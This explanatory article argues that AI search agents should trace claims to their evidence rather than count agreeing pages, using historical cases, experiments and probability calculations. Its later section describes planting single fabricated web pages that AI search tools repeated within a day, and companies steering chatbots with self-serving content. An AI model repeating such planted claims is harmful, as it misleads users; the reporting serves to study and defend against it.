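# Teaching AI agents to verify claims instead of counting sources that agree

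## Checking a claim and counting who repeats it

An AI agent that answers questions from the web has to decide which claims to believe. It can count the pages that state a claim, or it can check the claim against the evidence behind it. The two methods usually give the same answer, but they can differ when many of the pages draw on one source, because ten such pages may hold no more evidence than one. Researchers have begun to study whether agents notice when pages share a source, and whether training can teach them to check the evidence instead of counting pages.

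An agent here is a language model (a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more of it) that can use tools. It might query a search engine, read the results, then open a page or run code, choosing each step based on the result of the last. In retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler method, the model doesn't choose these steps. Software fetches documents when the user asks a question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. With both methods, the model receives multiple passages, often with nothing to show that one is a rewording of another.

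### One statistic on ten pages

In an invented example, a user asks what share of a country's public swimming pools closed for good between 2010 and 2020. A search finds ten pages that all give 38 percent.

The counting agent reads the ten pages, finds no disagreement and answers 38 percent, with high confidence and ten links.

The checking agent looks for the source of the number. Seven of the pages link to the newsletter of a swimming association. Two more give no source, but they appeared after the newsletter and repeat its misspelling of a town's name. The tenth page is the newsletter itself, which cites the public national register of pools. The agent downloads the register and runs a short program on it. The register lists 1,250 pools open in 2010, and 475 of them have a closing date before 2021, which gives the newsletter's figure of 38 percent. But 175 of those 475 also have a reopening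 date, because they had shut for repairs. That leaves 300 pools, or 24 percent, that closed for good.

Each of the ten pages is a *report*, meaning any page, article or message that states a claim. The newsletter's count of closures is their *evidence root*, the original observation, dataset, document or calculation from which reports derive. The other nine pages are *copies*, which repeat an earlier report, word for word or reworded, and add no new evidence. The register is the *primary source*, the place where someone first recorded the evidence. The claim's *lineage*, or provenance, is the record of which report derives from which, and the checking agent pieced it together from links, dates and a misspelt town. The agent's recount was a *re-derivation*, which means it worked out the claim again from the data, using steps that could have given a different result and in this case did. The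 counting agent's method could not have done so, because nine pages that copy a newsletter will match it whatever happened to the pools.

The counting agent relied on *corroboration by repetition*, which means treating the number of agreeing reports as support without asking whether they are independent. Accurate reports of a true claim agree even when they are independent, so the definition of independence concerns their errors. Reports are *independent* when their errors are unrelated once the truth of the claim is fixed. Two thermometers in one room should show the same temperature, but if they run off the same failing power supply, they will also go wrong together. That tendency is *dependence*, and it comes in degrees. A second association that made its own count from the register would not inherit the newsletter's mistake about repairs, but it would inherit any error in the register,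 such as pools that the clerks never entered. The checking agent would inherit those errors too, because its recount tested only the newsletter's figure, and somebody would have to telephone the pools to test the register.

Counting sources can be reasonable. Ten independent surveys of pool closures would be far stronger evidence than one, and probability theory has formulas for how much weaker that evidence is when the reports depend on one another. Counting also takes less work. The counting agent ran one search, while the checking agent traced ten pages, fetched a dataset and wrote a program.

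The extra work of checking matters because of how developers train agents. Much of the training uses rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With an *outcome reward*, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. If the newsletter had counted correctly, all ten pages would have given 24 percent, and both agents would have given that answer and received the same score, even though the checking agent did more work. A *process reward* depends on the agent's steps, such as which evidence it found and how it used it.

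### Circular reporting before AI

People made the counting agent's mistake long before language models wrote web pages. It is usually called circular reporting, in which one piece of information arrives by several routes and looks like several pieces.

On October 15, 2001, the CIA reported that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. A second CIA report, on February 5, 2002, added details, including what it presented as the verbatim text of the agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, both reports relied on information from one foreign government service, which press accounts widely identified as Italian. The claim then appeared in more authoritative documents. The British government stated in a white paper on September 24, 2002 that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium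 from Africa. American intelligence agencies included the Niger story in their joint estimate that October, and on January 28, 2003, President George W. Bush cited the British government's finding in the State of the Union address.

French intelligence also seemed to agree. But in March 2003 the US government learned that the French had based their first assessment on the same documents it had given to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectors. Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, quoted this finding from a Senate report and argued that the Italian, French and American reports all came from one set of papers.

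The papers were forgeries. An Italian journalist gave a set to the US embassy in Rome on October 9, 2002, and State Department analysts warned that month that they doubted the papers. The CIA did not examine them for months. The inspectors in Vienna saw the problem as soon as they had copies. The letterhead had flaws, officials had the wrong titles, and one document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which a calendar shows was a Friday. The CIA recalled its reports in April 2003.

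The case is less simple than its reputation, because at least one line of evidence, though thin, did not come from the forgeries. *Niger Conclusions*, a chapter of the Senate intelligence committee's 2004 report, found that until the documents arrived in October 2002, it was reasonable for analysts to suspect that Iraq may have been seeking African uranium. Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador whom the CIA sent to Niger in February 2002, had reported that a former prime minister met an Iraqi delegation in 1999 and believed it wanted uranium. In the Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium*, Wilson called that account legitimate but denied that it supported the administration's assertion that Iraq had tried to buy uranium. Talking Points Memo also treated Britain as a separate, more complicated case. In June 2003, after setting aside the forged evidence and reviewing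 the rest, the CIA told its director that it no longer had enough other reporting to conclude that Iraq had pursued uranium from abroad.

The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* recounts a Wikipedia hoax about the toaster that began as a joke, unlike the Niger reports, which went back to a document. On February 6, 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the toaster's inventor. A student called Alex changed the entry to say that Alan MacMasters, the classmate in the next seat, had invented it in Edinburgh in 1893. The Daily Mirror soon listed the MacMasters toaster among life-changing British inventions. A year later Alex wrote an article about the inventor, using an altered photograph of himself as the portrait, and kept adding to it. Various media repeated the additions, and Alex told the BBC that he would then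 cite those reports and the additions "would become fact."

This is a *circular citation*, a chain of sources that cite one another and lead back to no separate evidence. (The cartoonist Randall Munroe had named the Wikipedia version "citogenesis" in November 2011, less than three months before the toaster edit.) The article's footnotes led to real publications. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and the Bank of England put him on a longlist for the £50 note. The hoax lasted until July 2022, when a 15-year-old named Adam thought the portrait looked edited and posted his suspicion on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors heard of it and nominated the article for deletion in less than a day. Adam had examined the portrait, the one piece of evidence on the page that he could check for himself, and had not weighed the references.

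Finding the primary source is not always enough to correct an error once a trusted outlet has repeated it. In 2009 somebody entered the wrong release year, 1991, in Wikipedia's article on the Casio F-91W watch, and the BBC repeated it in 2011. Primary sources gave the year as 1989, but editors struggled to remove the error because the BBC is normally considered reliable. The correct year was restored only after a television station reported on the mistake in 2019.

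To prevent this, journalists have a rule that a second source counts only if it is independent of the first. In some situations, The New York Times has required at least two independent sources for a fact it does not attribute to a particular speaker. The Associated Press, in *When is it ok to use anonymous sources*, tells its reporters to attribute any disputable fact they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves, which keeps some of the lineage attached to the claim. In the Verification Handbook, a guide for reporters and emergency responders, *Verification Fundamentals* puts the question "How do you know that?" at the heart of the craft. The newsroom coach Rosalie Stemer adds "How else do you know that?", which calls for a second evidence root rather than a copy of the first.

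### How people weigh copies

Two sets of experiments have measured how well people without that training apply the rule.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants in a laboratory experiment to estimate an unknown number and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent, noisy signal about the number. Some participants saw all four signals. Others saw A's signal and reports from three intermediaries, each of which averaged A's signal with a different one of the other three. These participants knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could work out exactly how much the reports overlapped, and both groups had the same information.

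Suppose A's signal is 400 and the other three are 200 each. With no other information, a sensible estimate is the mean of the four, 250. A participant in the intermediary group sees 400, 300, 300 and 300, and can recover each hidden signal of 200 by doubling 300 and subtracting 400. A participant who averages the four displayed numbers gets 325, because A's signal carries five-eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

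Many participants made this kind of error, which Enke and Zimmermann call correlation neglect, and their estimates moved too far towards the signal they had in effect seen several times. Some corrected for the overlap, while others ignored it almost entirely. Weak arithmetic was not the main cause, since most participants could do the calculation and estimates improved markedly when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying independent signals.

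*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports five online experiments, each with 240 American adults in three groups of 80. In the first, participants read made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four favourable articles and one unfavourable, each citing a different expert. Another group read the same mix, except that all four favourable articles cited the same expert. The baseline group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that the economy would improve.

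A reader who counted experts would give the same rating to one expert cited four times as to one expert cited once. Participants came much closer to counting articles. Four separate experts raised the average rating 15 points above the baseline, and one expert cited four times raised it 13. The later experiments varied the material and the instructions:

| Experiment of Yousif and colleagues | Four separate sources: points above baseline | One source cited four times: points above baseline |
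|---|---|---|
| 1. News articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 | 11 |
| 3. As 1, but participants identified the sources before rating | 14 | 11 |
| 4. As 1, only participants who had said that separate sources are more believable | 20 | 14 |
| 5. News articles on a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

Inattention does not explain the pattern, because participants in every group picked out the cited sources from a list at rates well above chance. Extra content does not explain it either, at least in the second experiment, where all four favourable essays contained the same six facts and were attributed to students who could not verify them.

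In the fourth experiment, participants said before reading anything whether they would find articles more believable if each cited a different source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16 percent preferred the shared source. Even those who correctly chose separate sources then rated the shared source well above the baseline. The 6-point gap between their ratings of separate and shared sources was not statistically significant, but this group had only 79 people, too few to rule out that they discounted the copies somewhat. In the third experiment, participants did partly discount the shared source when Yousif and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest fifth of ratings in each group, and a repeat of the experiment gave the same result.

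People were nearly right when the sources were students who claimed to have seen, or not to have seen, a bear on the school grounds. Four articles quoting one witness moved readers only 4 points. People understand that retelling a sighting does not add another witness. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest where the truth is hard to observe directly, as with economic forecasts. They also allow that readers may have assumed four writers would choose the same expert only if that expert was persuasive. That inference would be fair if four journalists had each vetted the expert, but poor for the nine swimming-pool pages, whose writers never checked the register.

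## How much one more agreeing report is worth

People can give a repeated source too much weight only if there is a right weight. We can use probability theory to calculate that weight if we know how often a report is right and how strongly its errors correlate with those of the other reports.

### Adding evidence in log-odds

If a report on a claim is right 65 percent of the time, whether the claim is true or false, it will favour the claim 65 times in 100 when the claim is true and 35 times in 100 when it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies the odds on the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by the ratio of those two numbers, about 1.86. A claim that was as likely to be true as false before any report has odds of 1 to 1, so one favourable report raises them to 1.86 to 1, which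 is a probability of 65 percent.

Each further independent report that supports the claim multiplies the odds by 1.86. Taking the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, turns this multiplication into addition. Even odds have a log-odds of 0. Each independent report adds ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.619 if it supports the claim and subtracts the same amount if it denies it. Starting from even odds, six supporting reports bring the log-odds to 3.714, which is odds of 41 to 1, or a probability of 97.6 percent.

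A copy matches the original whether the claim is true or false, so once the agent has read the original, the copy's likelihood ratio is 1 and the logarithm of that ratio is 0. Six copies of one report therefore leave the claim's probability at 65 percent.

The same scale can measure a check. Suppose the agent re-derives the claim by a method that gives the right verdict 95 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds by 95/5 = 19, which adds 2.944 to the log-odds, as much as 4.8 independent reports would. A fail subtracts the same amount from the log-odds.

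| Evidence, starting from even odds | Log-odds | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.619 | 65% |
| Six copies of one report | 0.619 | 65% |
| Six independent reports | 3.714 | 97.6% |
| One report and a check that passes | 3.563 | 97.2% |
| One report and a check that fails | −2.325 | 8.9% |

So one report and one good check are worth nearly as much as six independent reports. The check can also lower the probability to 9 percent, which no number of copies could do.

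These figures assume that the check's errors are independent of the report's. That assumption easily fails, because the agent may use the same data as the report, as with the recount from the swimming-pool register. Suppose the check still passes 95 percent of true claims, but also half of the false claims that the report got wrong. A pass then multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, about as much as one more independent report, and raises the claim's probability to 78 percent instead of 97. A fail lowers it to 16 percent.

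### Reports that share some of their errors

Many reports from a common source are neither fully independent nor copies. For numerical estimates there is a short formula for these cases. Suppose that k sources estimate the same quantity, that their errors follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The average of the k estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, while the average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting these equal shows how many independent sources the k dependent ones are worth:

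n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependence between sources can greatly reduce their value. At a correlation of ρ = 0.3, ten sources are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. Adding more sources can never raise the total above 1/ρ, or 3.33.

A claim that is simply true or false needs a different model, and Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built one with two levels. To picture it, imagine a spokesman who announces whether a claim is true, and three reporters who each write down the announcement. The spokesman is right with probability a. Each reporter gets the announcement backwards with probability e, independently of the other two. A reporter's story is right if both people were right or if their mistakes cancelled out,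 so its reliability is

r = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Shao and colleagues held r at 0.65 and varied the dependence δ, the correlation between one reporter being right and another being right. Fixing r and δ also fixes the two error rates:

e = [1 − √(1 − 4(1 − δ)r(1 − r))] / 2  and  a = (r − e) / (1 − 2e)

At δ = 0.3, for example, the spokesman is right with probability a = 0.749 and each reporter errs with probability e = 0.199. All three stories support the claim with probability a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³ = 0.387 if it is true, and with probability (1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³ = 0.135 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is 2.87, and its logarithm is 1.054. One independent report is worth 0.619, so the three stories together are worth 1.054/0.619 = 1.702 independent reports.

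| Dependence δ | Spokesman right | Reporter errs | Second agreeing story adds | Third adds | All three are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A second agreeing story makes it less likely that the first reporter misheard, but it doesn't guard against a mistake by the spokesman. With a thousand reporters in the room, a reader would know exactly what the spokesman announced and would still be only 74.9 percent sure of the claim at δ = 0.3. That is equivalent to 1.77 independent reports, and three stories already provide nearly all of that evidence. The normal-distribution formula gives similar values for three reports, 1.875 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.364 at 0.6, but its ceilings of 3.33 and 1.67 are higher than the two-level model's 1.77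 and 1.28. The discount therefore depends on how the errors arise as well as on how strongly they correlate.

The top row of the table shows why reports shouldn't be discounted merely because they share a source. In that row, the spokesman never errs and the reporters make all the mistakes, so the three stories are as good as three independent witnesses. Each reporter listened to the announcement, so none of the stories is a copy. A reprint of one reporter's story would add no evidence at any level of dependence.

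### Why two simple ways of counting fail

Suppose two such spokesmen each have three reporters, and all six stories support the claim. Whatever δ is, an agent that counts every report will arrive at a probability of 97.6 percent, and one that counts each source once will arrive at 77.5 percent, the value of two independent reports. The first figure is correct only at δ = 0, and the second only at δ = 1. The correct probability is 89.2 percent at δ = 0.3 and 82.9 percent at δ = 0.6.

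Shao and colleagues also calculated how far each rule's estimate is from the correct probability when the stories need not agree. The numbers below are average squared differences, so 0 is perfect and 0.04 means an error of about 20 percentage points.

| Rule | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count only the earliest report from each source | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
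| Give each source one vote, by majority of its reports | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

The two "count once" rules differ when a source's reports split two to one. The dissenting report then cancels one of the other two, so the source is worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1. Majority voting gives it that weight, but taking the earliest report picks the dissenter a third of the time, which loses most of the evidence. In this model, an agent that does not know the dependence would therefore do better with majority voting, which has the smallest worst-case error of the three. Shao and colleagues instructed language models to use the earliest-report rule, and whether this helped depended on how each model had weighed the reports without the instruction.

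Reports can also be dependent because nobody knows exactly how reliable their source is. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the correct log-odds for this case in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*. Their formula counts each evidence root once, however many reports relay it, and estimates a source's reliability from its record. Before counting the record, it treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so a source with 12 correct and 6 incorrect past measurements has an expected reliability of 13/20, or 65 percent. If that source makes three separate observations that all support a claim, the odds are (13 × 14 × 15)/(7 × 8 × 9) = 5.4 to 1, or 84.4 percent. Three independent reports from sources known to be right exactly 65 percent of the time would give 86.5 percent. The three observations are worth only 2.7 such reports because, if the source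 is worse than its record suggests, all three observations are less reliable. A longer record would bring that number closer to 3.

### Whether a follower's agreement is evidence

Philosophers have argued over how much one more agreeing expert is worth. A layperson who cannot judge a subject may want to side with the majority of experts, but some of that majority may have taken their opinion from others.

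Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Write H for a claim, X for the event that the guru believes it and Y for the event that a follower does. The odds after hearing both are

odds before × P(X | H)/P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H)/P(Y | X and not H)

where P(X | H) means the probability of X if H is true. The last ratio is what the follower adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru for certain, whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. Nor does the follower have to be so devoted. One who adopts the guru's opinions 80 percent of the time, true and false alike, contributes 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right.

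A second person's agreement can add evidence in two ways, according to Goldman. The second person may reach the belief by a separate route, such as another experiment. Or they may hear the first expert's reasons, look for objections and find that the objections fail. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson who knows nothing about how experts influence one another may assume that they are independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often learn from the same few experts even when they don't influence each other directly. Pollock's assumption would be even riskier for an agent reading web pages that may have copied one another.

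David Coady objected that even an uncritical follower can be informative. Alves and Posselt illustrate his objection with a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate. People who repeat the forecast may know little about weather but still be good at judging forecasters. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record rely on the forecast, a newcomer has more reason to believe it.

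Jennifer Lackey took a related position in 2013. She distinguished parroting from what she called autonomous dependence, in which a person takes a belief wholly from somebody else but first considers whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence and compares the belief with what they already know. Lackey held that such a person's agreement adds support. She agreed that a parrot's agreement does not, but said this was because a parrot is irrational and so not the equal of the other experts. She therefore saw no need for a special principle about dependence.

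Zach Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, replied with an example in which nobody is irrational or copies anyone else. Millions of people judge a chick to be male by its strut, using a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that none of them can misapply. A listener should be 90 percent confident that they are right, the same as if one person had spoken, because everyone was bound to reach the same answer. Barnett concluded that dependence is a matter of whether a listener could have predicted the agreement in advance, and that copying is only the most common reason for dependence.

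Barnett's account also covers followers who vet their source. Suppose a student, Chad, will copy an exam answer from his classmate Beth only if he judges her reliable. His matching answer then supports hers by showing that he trusts her. His trust would be equally good evidence if he had missed the exam, so the matching answer adds nothing for a listener who already knows that he trusts her.

An example shows how Goldman and Coady can both be right. Suppose rain and no rain are equally likely, and a forecaster is equally likely to be good, with 80 percent of forecasts right, or useless, with 50 percent right. If the forecaster predicts rain, a newcomer should put the probability of rain at 65 percent. A neighbour who never looks at the sky repeats 90 percent of a good forecaster's forecasts and 30 percent of a useless one's. If the neighbour repeats this forecast, the probability that the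 forecaster is good rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the probability of rain rises to 72.5 percent. Because good forecasters are right more often, the neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one, and so is not a non-discriminating reflector by Goldman's own test.

But this support has a limit. Any number of neighbours could at most convince the newcomer that the forecaster is good, and a good forecaster is right only 80 percent of the time. To be more than 80 percent confident in the forecast, the newcomer needs evidence about the rain itself. Likewise, the nine pages that repeated the swimming newsletter could at most show that it is usually reliable, not that this count was right.

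### When a careful repeater adds evidence

A repeater who examines the claim itself can provide more evidence. Barnett describes a version of Chad who copies Beth's answer, looks it over and has a 50 percent chance of catching and correcting any mistake. Chad always agrees with a right answer and agrees with a wrong one half the time, so his agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right. If Beth's answer has a 65 percent chance of being right, his agreement raises that to 78.8 percent, slightly more than the 77.5 percent from two independent reports of the same quality. His agreement is therefore worth 1.12 such reports.

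In general, a repeater who catches a share c of the false claims and wrongly rejects a share f of the true ones multiplies the odds by

(1 − f) / (1 − c)

When c and f are both 0, the report is a copy and adds nothing. When c is 0.95 and f is 0.05, the ratio is 19, the same as for the 95 percent check. If an editor skims a story and catches a tenth of its errors, the editor's approval multiplies the odds by 1.11, which makes it worth about a sixth as much as an independent report.

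The formula applies when the agent chose the repeater before knowing whether they would repeat the claim. If twenty writers look at a false claim and each has a 50% chance of catching the error, about ten will publish it. An agent that searches for the claim will find those ten and may not notice the others, who dropped it.

Some pairs of agreeing reports are stronger evidence than two independent ones. Barnett considers two people who are each right five times in six. If one always copies the other, an answer they agree on has an 83 percent chance of being right. If they are independent, the chance is 96 percent. If their strengths are so different that they never make a mistake on the same question, an answer they agree on is certain to be right. This is a reason to check a claim with a method that has different weaknesses from the one that produced it.

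### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time and money, so an agent should not check everything. A check is worth doing only if some possible result would change what the agent does.

Suppose the agent must judge a claim true or false, and a wrong answer in either direction causes a loss of L. Let p be the probability of the more likely answer and q the accuracy of an independent check. Without the check, the agent gives the more likely answer and is wrong with probability 1 − p. If q is greater than p, the agent should adopt the check's result, and will be wrong with probability 1 − q. The check is then worth (q − p) × L, and the agent should run it if the resources it uses are worth less than that. If q is no greater than p, even a contrary result would not change the answer, so the check is worth nothing.

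If an agent has one report from a source that is right 65 percent of the time, and a wrong answer costs $100, a check that is right 95 percent of the time is worth $30. The agent should run the check if it costs $2 in computing time. After six independent, agreeing reports from such sources, the agent should skip the check, because a failed check would only lower the probability that the claim is true from 97.6 to 68 percent, and the agent would still call it true.

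| Six agreeing reports | Probability before the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 97.6% | $0 |
| Two sources with three reports each, δ = 0.3 | 89.2% | $6 |
| Two sources with three reports each, δ = 0.6 | 82.9% | $12 |
| Two sources with three reports each, δ = 1 | 77.5% | $17 |
| Copies of one report | 65% | $30 |

An agent that treats six copies of one report as six independent reports will be too confident in the claim. It will also calculate that a $30 verification is worth nothing, and so skip the step that could have exposed the error.

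A check is worth less if it shares the report's errors. The check described earlier, which passes half of the false claims the report got wrong, leaves the agent wrong 20.75 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. It is worth about $14 after a single report, still well above its $2 cost.

When one kind of mistake is much worse than the other, a check can be worthwhile even after six independent reports. Suppose that stating a false claim costs $10,000, as it might in medical advice, while withholding a true one costs $100. If the claim is 97.6 percent likely to be true, stating it has an expected cost of $238 and withholding it $98, so an agent without a check should withhold it. With the 95 percent check, the agent can state the claim after a pass and withhold it after a fail, which lowers the expected cost to $17 and makes the check worth $81.

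## How copied claims and model-written pages spread on the web

The value of checking a claim depends on how many of the agreeing pages are copies, and language models have made copies much easier to produce. A model can reword one claim for dozens of sites. An unsupported claim can then spread in a loop. Somebody publishes it, other sites reword it, an AI search tool retrieves several versions and cites them in a summary for the user, and new pages repeat that summary.

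### A search update that never happened

In 2025 Lily Ray, a search-marketing consultant, asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, for recent news about search engines. The answer described a "Perspective" update that Google had supposedly made to its ranking system that September. Google had made no such update, and it had not named its major updates for years. Perplexity cited two pages on marketing agencies' blogs, which Ray judged to be written by AI. When Ray published this account in *The AI Slop Loop* in 2026, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were still explaining how the update had changed search.

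Ray's working theory is that one model invented the update, automated sites copied and reworded it, and the search tools treated the number of pages as confirmation. The citations show that Perplexity relied on two unsupported pages, but they don't show which page copied which, or whether Perplexity would have answered differently if it had found only one.

Some companies start the loop on purpose because they want chatbots to recommend their products. An industry called generative engine optimisation advises them on how to do this. According to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*, companies use their own websites to post rankings that favour themselves, or pay Reddit users to write about their products. Such a ranking may be accurate, but it still comes from an interested party even if many sites reword it.

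AI models can also cite an entire encyclopedia written by AI. Elon Musk launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia, with AI-written articles and no human editors. In January 2026 The Guardian put more than a dozen questions to GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest model, which cited Grokipedia nine times. Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here* recounts the test and reports that Gizmodo's staff got similar citations. The model cited Grokipedia on obscure subjects, such as political structures in Iran, but not on subjects where the site was known to be misleading. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on a broad range of public sources and that ChatGPT shows which ones it used.

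Reporters chose those questions, so the nine citations are weak evidence of how often ordinary users see Grokipedia, and an answer that cites it is not necessarily wrong. The risk is that an agent will count Grokipedia and Wikipedia as independent sources. Much of Grokipedia appears to be adapted from Wikipedia, so a claim found in both may be one report and a rewording of it.

### Planting a false claim

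In January 2026, Ray tested how quickly a search tool would pick up an invented claim by publishing an AI-written article about another Google update that had never happened. Ray added the made-up detail that Google had signed off on the change over leftover pizza. In less than a day, AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results, presented the update as real. When asked about the pizza, they connected it to Google's real trouble with pizza questions in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the claim, but noted that it did not match Google's official announcements.

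Ray's site has many links from other sites, which might have given it an advantage. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, tried the same thing on a personal site with very few visitors. Germain published a made-up ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with Germain first. Ray quotes the BBC as reporting that Google's Gemini app, AI Overviews and ChatGPT had all repeated the ranking within 24 hours, but Anthropic's Claude had not. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says the experiment began with a tip that AI tools were easy to manipulate.

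Each claim rested on a single page, so neither needed repetition to succeed. The tests measured how fast a first report gets into AI answers when nothing on the web contradicts it. Two successes are not enough to show how often planted claims get through. Google told the BBC that such "data voids" can lower the quality of results and that it was working to stop AI Overviews from appearing in them. Obscure subjects are common, even if few people will ever search for hot-dog rankings, and they are also where ChatGPT cited Grokipedia.

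Feeds and scrapers (programs that copy web pages automatically) circulated Ray's article, and other sites covered it. Ray deleted the original to stop the spread, but a later search could still have found several pages that agreed.

Ray watched GPT-5.4, which OpenAI offered only to paying users, search more carefully to answer a question about a real Google update in March 2026. It worked through six rounds of reasoning and limited some of its searches to the pages of two specialists. Restricting searches this way avoids most of the copies but still relies on what the specialists wrote.

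### How much of the web models write

Three research groups have estimated how much text on the web comes from AI. All of them ran pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, through detectors, programs that look for statistical patterns typical of model writing.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* covers 55,400 English-language articles published between January 2020 and March 2026. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages of every kind for the Pew Research Center. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages.

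| Study | Pages counted | Share that AI wrote or edited |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New articles, January to March 2026 | 50% (mostly AI text) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All pages in a July 2026 sample | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Pages in that sample dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in August 2026 | 24% |

Much of the difference between the figures comes from which pages each group counted. The web still holds many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the AI-written share is lower among all pages than among new ones. The 35 percent figure is also less certain than the 10 percent, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 forecast by Europol, the EU's police agency, that AI would generate 90 percent of online content by 2026.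 All the figures are far below that forecast.

The gap between 10 and 24 percent is harder to explain, since both groups used the same archive and the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, added a second detector for English and corrected for the detectors' errors. Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that the detector flagged. The correction can matter a great deal. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of human-written pages and misses a share m of AI-written ones, the true share p of AI-written pages is

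p = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f)

Suppose a detector flags 10 percent of pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human-written ones. The true share of AI-written pages is 9.1 percent if the detector catches all of them and 18.4 percent if it misses half.

In Graphite's tests, its three commercial detectors flagged 1.4 to 1.8 percent of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written, though people almost certainly wrote them. The detectors missed an average of 0.07 to 2 percent of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Errors that small would change an estimate of 50 percent by less than one point. But Graphite did not test AI drafts that people had edited, or text from other models, and detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar material. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars, their second detector, caught only 15 percent of the non-English AI text in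 a benchmark, so they used it only on English pages.

Checks on detectors can also lack independence. The Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with Pangram 3.3, a commercial model from the same company, and the two agreed on 96 percent of pages. Most pages are human-written, so two detectors would often agree by chance. Pew's statistic for agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Visokay and colleagues considered a later commercial Pangram model for their own study but decided its errors were too closely tied to Open Pangram's to count as an independent reading.

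Several of the organisations involved have a commercial interest in the subject. Graphite advises companies on how to appear in AI search, and the three companies that supplied its detectors sell them. Pew and the university researchers behind the 24 percent estimate don't have that interest, though both relied on a detector that Pangram built.

The studies report different trends, but they can both be right. Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in the model-written share of all pages sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year to 8.1. Because new pages add to the old ones, the share of all pages can rise while the share of new articles stays level. Graphite would also miss any growth in pages that are not articles.

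Model-written text is most common on sites that few other sites link to. Visokay and colleagues estimated that it appears on 27.5 percent of pages in the least-linked group of sites and 11.6 percent in the most-linked group. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of it on only about 1 percent of pages with .gov or .edu addresses. An agent that looks for official records or university research is therefore less likely to encounter model-written text than one that accepts any page that answers the question.

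### When search results are mostly rewrites

The share of AI text among the pages search tools cite can differ from its share of the web, because the tools do not pick pages at random. Graphite's article on AI writing cites another Graphite study, which found that AI-written articles largely did not appear in Google and ChatGPT. But Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* reports that a detector classed 38.9 percent of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as partly or wholly AI-written, and 42.7 percent in June. Most questions in that sample asked for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in a city, and marketers write pages to answer such questions. In June the share was 46 percent for comparisons and 28 percent for general advice, so the overall figure should not be applied to everything people ask ChatGPT.

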